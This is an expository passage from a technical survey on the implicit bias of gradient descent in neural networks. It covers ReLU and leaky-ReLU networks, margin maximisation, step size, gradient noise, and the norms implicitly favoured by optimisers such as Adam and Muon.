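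Town, Lewis and colleagues proved in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (May 2026) that at such widths, as α tends to zero, gradient flow jumps from saddle to saddle, and one new neuron becomes active at each jump. As in diagonal linear networks, a counter for each neuron determines the order in which neurons activate. Each counter starts at −1 and rises at a rate equal to the length of the neuron's D, with time measured in units of log(1/α). The first neuron whose counter reaches zero grows at once and fits all the examples of its sign on which it is active. These examples then drop out of D for the other neurons, which turn towards the remaining examples.

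Suppose that in the example with targets 3, 4 and 1 there are only two neurons, both positive. Neuron A starts active on examples 1 and 2, and neuron B on examples 2 and 3. The lengths of D are 5/3 and √17/3, so A becomes active first, at time 0.6, and fits examples 1 and 2. Only example 3 is left for B, which becomes active at time 1.13. The network has learned

max(0, 3x_1 + 4x_2) + max(0, x_3).

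Half this network's squared norm is 5 + 1 = 6, compared with the minimum of 5.10. It also computes a different function from the minimum-norm network, since at the new input (0, −1, 1) it outputs 1 rather than 0.

An earlier theorem from 2025 had already shown that, with high probability, networks much narrower than 2^n miss the minimum norm. Town and colleagues proved that they do not miss it by much. Half the squared norm is at most

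5 (√n₊ + √n₋) max|y_i|

with high probability, where n₊ and n₋ count the positive and negative targets. If every target is 1 or −1, the minimum is √n₊ + √n₋, so the selected solution is at most five times larger. Using a separate neuron for each example would give n₊ + n₋. The bound holds because each new neuron fits about half of the remaining examples of its sign. If it were exactly half every time, the lengths would add up to √(n₊/2) + √(n₊/4) + …, or about 2.4√n₊.

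The description of the jumps assumes that the start is balanced, that activation patterns differ between neurons, and that a neuron whose output on an example reaches zero stays inactive on that example, as in standard software. The norm bound also requires the logarithm of the width to grow more slowly than about the eighth root of the smaller of n₊ and n₋. The bound does not show that the norm falls as the network gets wider, which remains open. In a simulation with six neurons and 64 orthonormal inputs, the loss fell in sudden drops at the times the counters predicted.

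### One and two neurons on high-dimensional data

Real inputs are rarely exactly orthogonal, but random vectors with many entries nearly are. In March 2026, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, analysed gradient descent on such data for a single neuron max(0, w·x) and for the two-neuron model

f(x) = max(0, w₊·x) − max(0, w₋·x),

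with fixed output weights. The loss here is half the sum of the squared errors, not divided by n. The inputs have mean zero and roughly independent components. If all directions have the same variance, the number of entries must be at least of order n². The targets can be arbitrary, as long as their absolute values stay between two positive bounds.

Both neurons start small and active on every example. With high probability, w₊ stays active on the examples with positive targets throughout training. It becomes inactive on those with negative targets after the first step and remains so. The reverse holds for w₋. After the first step, each neuron therefore performs ordinary linear regression on the examples whose targets match its sign.

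The endpoint is close to the minimum-norm solution but generally differs from it. Let Λ be the sum of the variances of the input entries, which is roughly the squared length of an input. Lai and colleagues proved that the selected w₊ is at a distance of order √(n₋/Λ) from the minimum-norm one, with matching upper and lower bounds. For w₋, the distance is of order √(n₊/Λ). A single positive neuron has the same gap as w₊, and it reaches the minimum-norm solution exactly if all the targets are positive.

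An example with two orthogonal inputs shows where the gap comes from. The inputs x_1 and x_2 each have squared length 100, their targets are 1 and −1, and one positive neuron starts near zero and trains with step size 0.005. The first step gives w = 0.005x_1 − 0.005x_2. The second example is now inactive, so the x_2 component of w stays fixed and training ends at 0.01x_1 − 0.005x_2, whereas the minimum-norm solution is 0.01x_1. Under gradient flow, w·x_2 would stop at zero, leaving no gap. The theorem's step sizes are between two constants divided by Λ, so the first step always overshoots zero in this way.

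The distance in the example is 0.05, and the minimum-norm solution has length 0.1. If the squared length of the inputs rises to 10,000 and the step size falls in proportion, the distance becomes 0.005 and the length becomes 0.01. More dimensions therefore reduce the absolute distance, but not the distance relative to the size of the weights.

The all-active start is also essential with so few neurons. In simulations with random initial weights and a single positive neuron, if that neuron started inactive on an example with a positive target, it stayed inactive on it, so training could not fit the example. Extensions to more neurons so far require groups of neurons that start active on separate sets of examples.

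The guarantees are weaker for arbitrary data. Even for one ReLU neuron, no non-trivial penalty on the weights exactly describes which solution is selected, as a later section explains. Vardi reports that if gradient flow from zero fits the data, the norm of w is at most twice the smallest possible.

### Small ReLU networks need not minimise rank

Early alignment reduces the number of directions in the hidden layer, which suggests a bias towards low rank like that of matrix factorisation. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) showed that this bias can fail with two training examples. Their network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases. The training inputs are unit vectors at an angle between 90 and 180 degrees, and the targets are linearly independent unit vectors.

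A network whose hidden weight matrix has rank 1 can fit such data. Its two hidden neurons have weight vectors pointing in opposite directions, so each neuron is active on one example, and the output weights scale each neuron's output to match the label. But if gradient flow starts from weights below a fixed size and reaches zero loss, the hidden weight matrix has rank 2. The weight vector of a neuron active on only one example moves only along that input, so if it starts near zero, it ends up pointing almost exactly along the input. Because the two inputs are less than 180 degrees apart, the two weight vectors do not end up pointing in opposite directions.

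The solution is often not close to rank 1. If the output weights start at zero and the hidden weights start small with random directions, then with probability at least 1/8, training fits the data with two hidden weight vectors of comparable length, at an angle well away from 0 and 180 degrees. An experiment with inputs about 90.6 degrees apart and starting weights of length 10⁻⁴ suggested that the probability is much higher than 1/8.

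These theorems are about the weights, but in this case the rank of the hidden matrix also affects the function. At rank 1, the output depends on the input along a single direction, and both kinks lie on the same line through the origin. At rank 2, the kinks lie on two different lines.

Timor and colleagues also found that, in sufficiently deep ReLU networks, minimising the parameter norm among zero-loss solutions does favour low rank, giving weight matrices that are, on average, close to rank 1. Gradient flow with squared loss is not known to find these minimum-norm solutions in deep ReLU networks, but weight decay encourages them by penalising the norm directly.

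## Which function does a two-layer ReLU network select under logistic loss?

Once a ReLU network trained with logistic loss classifies every training example correctly, its weights keep growing, as in a linear classifier, and only their direction matters, whereas finite weights can fit the data exactly under squared loss. Training favours directions with a large margin relative to the size of the weights, but the general theorem guarantees only a KKT point of the margin-maximisation problem, whose margin can be far from the largest possible. Researchers have proved stronger results for very wide networks and for some kinds of data.

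### The margin in the space of weights

Take the two-layer network

f(x) = a_1 max(0, w_1·x) + … + a_m max(0, w_m·x),

where a constant entry in x can replace the hidden biases. Multiplying every weight by c > 0 turns each term into (c a_j) max(0, c w_j·x), which is c² times the original term. The network is therefore homogeneous of order 2, and scaling its weights never changes the sign of a prediction. A ReLU network with k layers and no biases is homogeneous of order k. An output bias breaks the property, because it grows by a factor of c while the rest of the output grows by c².

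Let θ be the vector of all the weights, ρ its length, and q_i = y_i f(x_i). The normalised margin is the smallest q_i divided by ρ². Finding the direction with the largest normalised margin is equivalent to minimising ‖θ‖² subject to q_i ≥ 1 for every example.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that gradient flow leads to KKT points of this problem. Their theorem covers homogeneous networks of any depth, including ReLU networks, and losses with an exponential tail. It assumes that at some time the loss, summed over the examples, falls below 1 for the exponential loss or log 2 for the logistic loss. With the exponential loss, each example contributes e^(−q_i), so a sum below 1 means that every q_i is positive and the network classifies every example correctly. From then on, the loss tends to zero and the weights grow without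 bound. Every limit point of θ/ρ is the direction of a KKT point.

This leaves open whether θ/ρ settles on one direction. Lyu and Li gave an example of a smooth homogeneous function for which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) ruled this out for networks built from standard layers such as ReLU, convolution and max-pooling by showing that the path of θ/ρ has finite length. Both theorems apply to networks of any width and starting weights of any size, but they assume that training reaches the low loss.

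For gradient descent with finite steps, Lyu and Li assume that the network's output is twice continuously differentiable in the weights. This excludes ReLU activations but allows cubed ReLU.

### Why the smoothed margin rises

The proof replaces the smallest q_i with a smooth approximation. Let L be the exponential loss, e^(−q_1) + … + e^(−q_n), and define the smoothed margin as

log(1/L) / ρ².

L is at least its largest term and at most n times that term, so log(1/L) lies between min_i q_i − log n and min_i q_i. The smoothed and normalised margins therefore differ by at most (log n)/ρ², which tends to zero as the weights grow.

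Differentiating f(cθ) = c² f(θ) with respect to c at c = 1 gives θ·∇f = 2f. Under gradient flow, the length of θ then obeys

ρ (dρ/dt) = θ·(dθ/dt) = 2 (e^(−q_1) q_1 + … + e^(−q_n) q_n) ≥ 2 L log(1/L),

because every q_i is at least log(1/L). The loss falls at the rate ‖dθ/dt‖². This is at least (dρ/dt)², since the weights can turn as well as lengthen. Together, these facts give

d/dt log log(1/L) = (−dL/dt) / (L log(1/L)) ≥ 2 (dρ/dt)² / (ρ dρ/dt) = 2 d(log ρ)/dt.

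So log(1/L) grows at least as fast as ρ² in relative terms, which means the smoothed margin never falls, and it rises whenever the direction of θ changes. Because the margin is bounded above, there are arbitrarily late times at which the direction changes very slowly compared with the growth of log ρ. At those times, θ points almost exactly along the negative gradient, which is a combination of the vectors y_i ∇f(x_i) with coefficients e^(−q_i), and in the limit this alignment becomes the KKT condition.

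The margin can rise slowly. For a network of order 2, ρ grows only like √(log t). When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a constant step size, the normalised margin was about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 passes through the data. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³ and the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Both runs used stochastic gradient descent, which the theorem does not cover.

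### A KKT point need not be a local optimum

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives a case with two neurons and two training examples in which training fails to maximise the margin. The inputs are x_1 = (1, ¼) and x_2 = (−1, ¼), both with label +1. Suppose the first neuron starts active on both inputs with a positive output weight, and the second starts inactive on both. The second neuron receives no gradient, so its weights never change. The first neuron's weights grow without bound, and its input weights turn towards (0, 1). After rescaling to a margin of 1, the limit is w_1 = (0, 2) and a_1 = 2, with all the second neuron's weights at zero. The sum of squared weights is 8.

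Using one neuron for each example needs much less. If the first neuron points along x_1 and the second along x_2, each is inactive on the other's example, and the sum is about 3.9. The two solutions are also different functions. Training selects

f(x) = 4 max(0, second entry of x),

which outputs 0 at the new input (1, 0), where the two-neuron solution outputs 0.94.

The selected solution is a KKT point but not even a local minimum, because a small change reduces the sum of squared weights while keeping both outputs at 1. The first neuron's contribution is a_1w_1 = (0, 4). Replacing it with (s, 4 − 4s) for a small positive s leaves the first example's output at 1 but lowers the second's to 1 − 2s. A tiny second neuron along x_2 can supply the missing 2s. If both neurons are balanced, tilting the first reduces the sum by about 8s, and adding the second increases it by about 3.9s.

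If the input weights have uniformly random directions and the output weights have random signs, about 0.6% of starts lead to this failure, counting both choices of active neuron. Vardi and colleagues note that the gap between the selected sum of squares and the minimum can be arbitrarily large. With inputs (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the selected sum is about 50 times the minimum, although only about one start in 100,000 leads to this solution.

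They also worked out what a KKT point guarantees in other cases, provided that gradient flow reaches it from a sufficiently low loss.

| Network | Condition on the limit | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | none | global optimum |
| Two-layer diagonal linear | none | not always a local optimum |
| Two-layer diagonal linear | no hidden neuron has zero input weights | global optimum |
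| Two-layer ReLU | no hidden neuron has zero input weights | not always a local optimum |
| Two-layer ReLU | no hidden neuron receives zero input on any training example | local optimum, not always global |

The diagonal network fails when the weights behind a useful coefficient start at exactly zero. In the earlier example with input (1, 2), training can then end at (1, 0) instead of (0, 0.5), even at depth two.

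Researchers have still derived results from the KKT conditions alone. Vardi and colleagues list a bound on the error of two-layer networks that take a single number as input, a proof that some networks are easy to fool with small changes to their inputs, and a method for reconstructing training examples from trained weights.

### Very wide networks

The two-neuron failure depends on the absence of other neurons. While both examples have the same loss, a small neuron with a positive output weight and direction u grows at a relative rate proportional to

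max(0, u·x_1) + max(0, u·x_2).

This is 0.5 for u = (0, 1) and 1.03 for u along x_1, so a neuron pointing along x_1 would grow about twice as fast as the one training selected and eventually overtake it.

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved a version of this idea for infinitely wide networks. The neurons' initial directions cover the whole sphere, and gradient flow trains both layers on a loss with an exponential tail. If training converges in the sense described below, the selected function has the largest margin among all functions whose variation norm (essentially the smallest total of |a_j|‖w_j‖, as in the previous section) is at most 1. Maximising the margin in this norm is a convex problem, and training finds its global optimum even though the loss is not convex in the weights.

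The theorem assumes that both the relative influence of the examples on the gradient and the distribution of the neurons' directions, weighted by their size, converge. Chizat and Bach left the proof of this convergence as an open problem. The theorem also requires the output to be differentiable in the weights, which excludes plain ReLU but allows squared ReLU. For ReLU, they proved a more limited result that replaces the finite training set with a continuous distribution of inputs and adds an assumption they consider too strong. The theorem does not specify how wide the network must be or how long it must train.

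Ji and Telgarsky proved a version for finite networks of squared-ReLU units with fixed output signs and inputs of length at most 1. If at some time every neuron's direction is within ε of its limit, and every point on the sphere is still within ε of the direction of some neuron of each sign, then the final margin is at most 4ε below the infinite-width optimum. This condition is hard to meet because the number of neurons needed to cover a sphere grows exponentially with its dimension.

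When only the output layer is trained, the hidden neurons keep their random input weights, and the model is a linear classifier on their outputs. Training then maximises a different margin, measured relative to the l2 norm of the output weights. As the width grows, the classifier approaches a kernel support vector machine, which is a maximum-margin classifier in a space of functions defined by the random neurons.

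Concentrating the output weight on a few neurons increases the kernel norm but not the variation norm. Suppose that f is an average over many neurons with input weights of length 1, and that only a fraction ε of them contribute, each with output weight 1/ε. The average absolute output weight is 1 for every ε. The root mean square, which determines the kernel norm, is 1/√ε, or 10 if one neuron in a hundred contributes. Minimising the kernel norm therefore favours spreading the weight, while minimising the variation norm allows a function to rely on a few directions. A single ReLU unit has finite variation norm but infinite kernel norm.

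Chizat and Bach compared training both layers with training only the output layer in ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units. They placed nine clusters of points on a 3 × 3 grid in the first two input dimensions and gave each cluster a random label. Any further dimensions contained only uniform noise. With two-dimensional inputs, training both layers gave decision boundaries made of straight pieces, while training only the output layer gave smooth curves. In higher dimensions, training both layers gave a lower test error. They tested this by varying the number of examples in 15 dimensions and the number of dimensions with 256 examples, averaging over 20 runs.

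Their error bounds are consistent with this advantage. Both bounds contain a power of R/Δ, where R is the largest input length and Δ is the distance between the classes. The exponent can be just above 2.5 for the variation norm, because two dimensions are enough to separate the classes, while for the kernel norm in 15 dimensions it is just above 9.

A single training run can also show more than one bias. In two dimensions, Chizat and Bach drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of 40 and used a small initial step size. The network first approached the maximum-margin classifier of its lazy regime, and much later the maximum-margin classifier for the variation norm. Moroshko and colleagues found the same order in diagonal classifiers.

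### When leaky-ReLU networks have a linear boundary

A leaky ReLU, φ(z) = max(z, δz) with δ between 0 and 1, replaces the flat part of ReLU with a gentle slope, so no neuron becomes completely inactive. For two kinds of data, two-layer leaky-ReLU networks select a linear decision boundary, although they can represent nonlinear ones.

The first kind of dataset is linearly separable and symmetric, where symmetric means that for every training input x with label y, −x is also a training input, with label −y. Lyu, Li, Wang and Arora proved in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) that on such data, gradient flow from small starting weights converges to the linear classifier with the largest l2 margin, even when the network has finite width.

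A calculation for early training shows where the simplicity comes from. While f is close to zero, all examples have the same influence on the gradient. An example pulls a neuron that has a positive output weight in the direction y φ′(w·x) x, where φ′ is the slope of φ. Its mirror image pulls the neuron in the direction y φ′(−w·x) x. One of the two slopes is 1 and the other is δ, so the pair's combined pull is (1 + δ) y x wherever the neuron points. All neurons with positive output weights therefore turn towards the sum of the y_i x_i, and those with negative output weights turn the opposite way. If the two groups have equal strength A, the network computes

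A φ(w·x) − A φ(−w·x) = A (1 + δ) w·x,

which is a linear function. The same cancellation occurs with plain ReLU, where δ = 0, but the theorem covers only positive δ. Vardi and colleagues report that the 2021 work also includes leaky-ReLU examples with KKT points that do not maximise the margin, so the result depends on the data.

Vardi mentions other proofs that leaky-ReLU networks converge to linear classifiers under different assumptions. Frei and co-authors (2023) proved that, for nearly orthogonal inputs, gradient flow on the hidden weights with fixed output weights leads to a hidden weight matrix of rank at most 2 and a linear decision boundary.

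The case of exactly orthogonal inputs takes only a few lines. Fix each output weight at s_j = 1 or −1. At a KKT point,

w_j = s_j (λ_1 y_1 φ′(w_j·x_1) x_1 + … + λ_n y_n φ′(w_j·x_n) x_n),

with every λ_i ≥ 0. Because the inputs are orthogonal, only the i-th term affects w_j·x_i. If λ_i were zero, every neuron would output zero on example i, and the margin constraint would fail. So every λ_i is positive, and because φ′ is never zero, w_j·x_i has the same sign as s_j y_i. All neurons with s_j = 1 therefore have the same slope on each example, which gives them the same weight vector, v. The neurons with s_j = −1 likewise share a vector u, and the rank is at most 2.

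If k₊ neurons have weights v and k₋ neurons have weights u, the output is

f(x) = φ(k₊ v·x) − φ(k₋ u·x).

Since φ is strictly increasing, f is positive exactly when k₊ v·x > k₋ u·x, so the decision boundary is a hyperplane, although f bends in two places.

Both steps fail for plain ReLU. Take the orthogonal inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label +1, and two positive neurons. If one neuron starts active only on the first input and the other only on the second, neither ever receives a gradient from the input on which it is inactive. Their weight vectors end up pointing along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the sum of squared weights at margin 1 is 2. Two neurons that both have weights (½, ½) would reach the same margin with a sum of 1. With a leaky ReLU, each neuron would also receive a gradient from the other input and would eventually become active on it.

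If we change the label of (0, 1) to −1 and use one neuron of each sign, plain ReLU gives max(0, x_1) − max(0, x_2), where x_1 and x_2 are the entries of the input. This is zero whenever both entries are negative, so the network assigns no label there. With δ = 0.1, the leaky network outputs about 0.11 at (−1, −2), and its boundary is the full line x_1 = x_2.

### Networks that are only nearly homogeneous

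Output biases and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, break homogeneity. Lyu and Li also saw the normalised margin rise in networks with biases, but their theorem did not cover these networks. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to many such networks under the exponential loss.

Their condition relaxes the identity θ·∇f = M f, which holds for homogeneous networks of order M and underlies the smoothed-margin proof. In a near-homogeneous network, the two sides may differ by an amount that grows no faster than ρ^(M−1), where ρ is the length of θ. The output can grow no faster than ρ^M, and its gradient no faster than ρ^(M−1). For example, if we add an output bias b to a two-layer ReLU network, θ·∇f differs from 2f by |b|, which is at most ρ. As ρ grows, b/ρ² goes to zero, so f/ρ²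 approaches its value for the network without the bias, which is homogeneous. The margin problem in the theorem uses this homogeneous part of f.

The condition covers ReLU and smooth variants such as softplus and GELU, as well as pooling, convolution and residual connections. Standard residual networks satisfy it without batch normalisation. Normalisation layers and softmax attention do not satisfy it, because their outputs stay bounded as their inputs grow. Kunin and colleagues' theorem covers some normalised networks separately.

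Cai and colleagues proved that, under gradient flow, a modified margin rises and the weights converge in direction. Showing that the limit is a KKT point also requires assuming that the output is continuously differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth variants of it.

The network must also reach a lower loss than a homogeneous one. The average exponential loss over the n examples has to fall below

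e^(−P(ρ))/n,

where P is a polynomial of degree at most M − 1 that bounds the difference between the network and its homogeneous part. For a homogeneous network, P is zero and the threshold is 1/n. In the example with an output bias, P(ρ) = ρ. With 100 examples and ρ = 10, the threshold falls from 0.01 to about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. At that loss every q_i exceeds ρ, and hence |b|, so the network would classify all the examples correctly even without its bias.

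If the homogeneous part can separate the data well enough, scaling up its weights always produces weights that meet this condition. This does not prove that training reaches them. Cai and colleagues proved that it does in one example, a two-layer leaky-ReLU network with residual connections, trained from zero weights on symmetric, separable data in the limit of small steps.

Their results also hold for gradient descent with any constant step size η, provided that the output is twice differentiable in the weights and its second derivatives do not grow too fast. The results then apply only once the loss has fallen below a threshold proportional to 1/η, so a larger step size requires a lower loss.

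## How do step size, gradient noise and the choice of optimiser change the selection?

Most of the theorems so far describe gradient flow, or gradient descent with steps small enough to behave like it. Larger steps rule out some fits. Gradient noise changes which fit training reaches, and some kinds keep moving the weights after the model fits the data. Optimisers other than gradient descent favour a large margin in a different norm.

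### Large steps rule out sharp solutions

Take a single weight x and the loss ½hx², whose sharpness is h. One step of gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = (1 − ηh) x(t).

x shrinks to zero if ηh is below 2 and grows if ηh is above 2, because each step then overshoots the minimum by more than the previous error. With several weights, the same rule applies separately along each eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives, so stability depends on the largest eigenvalue, the sharpness. Because a smooth loss is nearly quadratic close to a minimum, gradient descent cannot settle stably at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η.

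The minima of the loss (uv − 1)² form the curve uv = 1. Their sharpness is 2(u² + v²), as Josz (2026) notes in *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent*. It is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The stability condition becomes u² + v² < 1/η. A step size of 0.1 therefore rules out fits in which one weight is more than 9.9 times the other, and a step size of 0.4 rules out ratios above 2.

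Gradient flow conserves u² − v², but a finite step multiplies this difference by

1 − 4η²(uv − 1)².

When gradient descent approaches a minimum that is too sharp for its step size η, the error uv − 1 grows in magnitude. Each step then shrinks u² − v² by a larger proportion, so the weights become more equal in size. From (3, 0.3) with η = 0.05, gradient descent ends near (3.00, 0.33), where the sharpness is 18.3. With η = 0.15, that minimum is unstable because its sharpness exceeds the stability limit 2/η, which is 13.3. The error goes from −0.1 to −2.1 in six steps, and the run then settles at (1.68, 0.60), where the sharpness is 6.3.

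Both endpoints have the same product, so here the step size changes the weights but not the predictor. In other cases it can change the predictor too. In the diagonal network b_j = u_j² − v_j² trained on b1 + 2 b2 = 2, the sharpness of a fit is at least 4|b1| + 16|b2|. This lower bound is 16 at (0, 1), the fit that gradient flow selects from tiny initial weights, but only 8 at (2, 0). With η = 0.15, gradient descent cannot settle at any fit with b2 above 2/3, however small α is.

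Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when neural networks are trained by full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness often rises to about 2/η, the stability limit, and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability.

In the product example, balancing stops once the model fits, because the gradient vanishes. Josz avoids this by dividing the gradient by its length, so steps stay large near a fit. Each step then multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²/(u² + v²). If the first steps are small enough, and the step sizes then fall so slowly that the sum of their squares is infinite, the method converges to (1, 1) or (−1, −1) from almost every starting point.

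### Finite steps shrink the effective initialisation

In the diagonal network, one step multiplies u_j by 1 − 2ηg_j and v_j by 1 + 2ηg_j. Gradient flow keeps the product u_j v_j at α², but a finite step multiplies it by 1 − 4η²g_j². The coefficients at the end of training are therefore

b_j = 2α_j² sinh(ν_j),

where α_j² is α² times all of these factors. The vector ν is a combination of the inputs, apart from terms of third order in the step size. Training ends close to the minimiser of the potential for gradient flow, except that each coefficient now has its own, smaller initialisation scale α_j.

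Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021) showed that, in a continuous-time model of stochastic gradient descent, gradient noise lowers the effective scale and so leads to sparser solutions than gradient flow. Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this result for ordinary step sizes in two-layer diagonal networks. They found that large steps help stochastic gradient descent find sparse solutions but hinder full-batch gradient descent.

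The difference depends on which scales shrink, since a smaller α_j means a heavier penalty on |b_j|. The earlier sparse-regression problem has 100 Gaussian inputs and five true coefficients of 1/√5. With the loss averaged over the examples, the squared full-batch gradient at b = 0 averages about 0.21 for the five true coefficients and 0.01 for the others. Full-batch steps therefore add most of the extra penalty to the coefficients that the sparse solution needs. If each step uses one random example, the averages are 1.4 and 1, so all the scales shrink much faster and at similar rates.

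In October 2026, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extended this analysis to deeper networks. The calculation is short at depth three with b_j = u_j³, where one step changes 1/u_j to

1/u_j + 3ηg_j + 9η²g_j²u_j + …

The term 3ηg_j is the one gradient flow would produce. The next term is never negative, so it has the same effect as a smaller starting weight (a larger 1/α). Bartolomaeus and Rauhut proved that, at every depth, this perturbation is at most proportional to the largest step size. An earlier argument required exponentially small steps or allowed exponentially large errors.

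The perturbation is largest for coefficients that move a lot, which are mostly those that end up nonzero, so Bartolomaeus and Rauhut note that it does not directly promote sparsity. But if the steps are small enough that no penalty weight changes by more than half, and the inputs satisfy a null space property of order 9s, training from small weights still comes close to a non-negative vector with s nonzero entries. Their full-batch theorem covers coefficients of both signs, while their mini-batch theorem covers only non-negative ones. In simulations with 20 measurements of a 100-entry vector, the perturbation grew linearly with the step size, and training converged even at steps larger than the theorem allows.

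### Label noise can erase a large initialisation

Mini-batch noise fades as the model fits the data, because every example's gradient tends to zero, and the scales α_j then stop shrinking. Label noise does not fade. Suppose that we add σ or −σ at random to the target at every step. At an exact fit, the gradient for example i is then σx_i or −σx_i, and each step still multiplies u_j v_j by 1 − 4η²σ²x_ij². After t steps, α_j² has shrunk by a factor of roughly

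exp(−4η²σ²m_j t),

where m_j is the average of x_ij² over the examples. With η = 0.01, σ = 1 and m_j = 1, lowering the effective scale from 1 to 0.01 takes about 23,000 steps. A network that starts in the lazy regime can therefore end at a sparse solution.

The penalty on |b_j| grows like log(1/α_j²), so in the long run it is proportional to m_j, the mean square of input entry j. If all entries have the same mean square, this gives the ordinary l1 norm. In the toy equation the mean squares are 1 and 4, and training drifts towards (2, 0). That fit is sparse and the flattest, but it does not have the smallest l1 norm. The step size must be small, or the noise keeps the coefficients fluctuating around the limit. Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion proved in 2022 that a continuous-time version of label-noise training in this model solves a Lasso problem, which adds an l1 penalty to the squared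 loss.

### One-way jumps to lower rank

Weight decay also prevents the gradient noise from vanishing, because the penalty keeps the model from fitting the data exactly. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) studies this effect in matrix completion with linear networks of depth three or more. The loss with the penalty λ‖θ‖², where θ contains all the weights, can have local minima of several ranks. Full-batch gradient descent may get stuck at one whose rank is higher than the data require.

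Suppose all layers share a singular value s, and let g be the derivative of the data loss with respect to the matching singular value of the product. With N layers and small steps,

ds/dt = −s^(N−1) g − 2λs.

At depth three, the second term outweighs the first whenever s is below 2λ/|g|, so a singular value that becomes this small keeps shrinking. At depth two, both terms are proportional to s, so there is no such threshold.

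Stochastic gradient descent can push a singular value below the threshold by chance. If it happens to sample known entries from only r columns for long enough, weight decay shrinks the rest of the matrix almost to zero. Wang and Jacot proved that, for small enough λ and η and every r ≥ 1, training eventually enters a region of matrices with rank approximately r or less and never leaves it. If training continues indefinitely, the rank therefore falls to about 1 even if the data require more, so training has to stop before the rank falls too low.

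The wait can be extremely long. The theorem's lower bound on the chance of a jump is (r/d)^T, where d is the smaller dimension of the matrix and T is of order 1/(λη). For a 2 × 2 matrix with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, this is about 10⁻¹⁵ if we ignore constants and logarithms. In an experiment with these values, a three-layer network jumped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. Wang and Jacot then reduced the penalty and the step size to fit the data. Runs that branched off after the jump recovered the missing entry, but earlier branches did not. In a harder version of the problem, five networks of depth four all jumped within 5,000 steps, while five of depth three did not. The proof needs independent sampling at every step, whereas standard training shuffles the data and uses each example once per pass.

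### The effective width of ReLU networks

Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) showed in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* that noise and weight decay have a related effect on two-layer ReLU networks, whose neurons end up pointing in a limited number of directions even if the network is infinitely wide. No two directions have the same pattern of active, inactive and borderline examples. There are at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs into an active and an inactive side. For n different inputs on a line, P is 2n, so the bound is 4n − 1.

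The loss is the mean squared error plus weight decay. Each step uses a random example and also adds Gaussian noise to the weights. For a neuron with output weight a and input weights w, including the bias, the pull of the data and the penalty amount to a potential

−a (w·D) + ½λ(a² + ‖w‖²),

where D is the average of the active inputs weighted by their errors, as in the section on squared loss. In the long run, the density of neurons is highest where this potential is lowest, and as the added noise tends to zero, the neurons concentrate there. For a fixed set of active examples, the lowest values lie along D if a is positive and along −D if a is negative. This explains, roughly, why there are about two directions per set.

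Unlike the theorems on early alignment and orthogonal inputs, this one needs neither special data nor small initial weights. However, it takes the width to infinity, the step size to zero and the training time to infinity before it removes the added noise, and it does not establish how quickly a finite network approaches this limit. In a simulation with 1,000 neurons and two-dimensional inputs, the weights did align along a few directions.

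### Each optimiser has its own norm

Gradient descent moves along the gradient. Steepest descent generalises it by choosing, among all steps of size 1 in a given norm, the one that lowers the loss fastest. Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices introduced in 2024, is steepest descent with momentum in the spectral norm (the largest singular value). Adam's steps resemble the sign of the gradient, which is the steepest descent step when the norm is the largest absolute entry. Signum uses the same norm but takes the sign of a running average of gradients. The table gives the step for a gradient matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), ignoring its sign and overall size.

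| Optimiser | Rows of the step | Norm that defines the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1), (1, 2) | l2 norm of all weights |
| Signum, Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | largest absolute weight |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | largest singular value of any layer |

On separable data, each method tends to produce a large margin relative to its own norm, because it reduces the loss the most for a given growth in that norm. For example, if a linear classifier is trained on the single input (1, 2) with label +1, gradient descent from zero moves the weights along (1, 2), while sign descent moves them along (1, 1). When both weight vectors are scaled so that their largest entry is 1, the output is 2.5 for gradient descent and 3 for sign descent.

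*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves that the same norms apply to nonlinear networks. As with gradient flow, the theorems guarantee only a KKT point of the margin problem. They cover continuous-time versions of the optimisers with full-batch gradients and losses such as the logistic loss. The network's output must be continuously differentiable in the weights, which allows squared ReLU but not plain ReLU. Unlike the gradient-flow results, the theorems also assume that the direction of the weights converges and that the limit has a positive margin.

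The step size η(t) must have an infinite integral but fall faster than t^(1/M − 1), where M is the order of homogeneity. For a two-layer network, this means faster than 1/√t. With this decay, momentum eventually stops mattering. The logarithm of the gradient changes at a rate of order ρ^(M−1) η, where ρ is the size of the weights and grows no faster than the integral of η. This rate therefore tends to zero, so an average of recent gradients points in nearly the same direction as the current gradient. For Adam, the ratio of its two running averages then approaches the sign of the gradient in every non-negligible entry.

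The theorem for Adam leaves out the constant ε. If ε were included, it would eventually exceed the gradients and make Adam behave like gradient descent, as it does in linear classification.

People often use Muon for weight matrices and Adam for the remaining weights. The relevant norm is then the larger of the largest absolute value among Adam's weights and the largest singular value among Muon's matrices, with the singular value multiplied by the ratio of Adam's base step size to Muon's. Doubling Muon's base step size halves this ratio, so the matrices count half as much in the norm.

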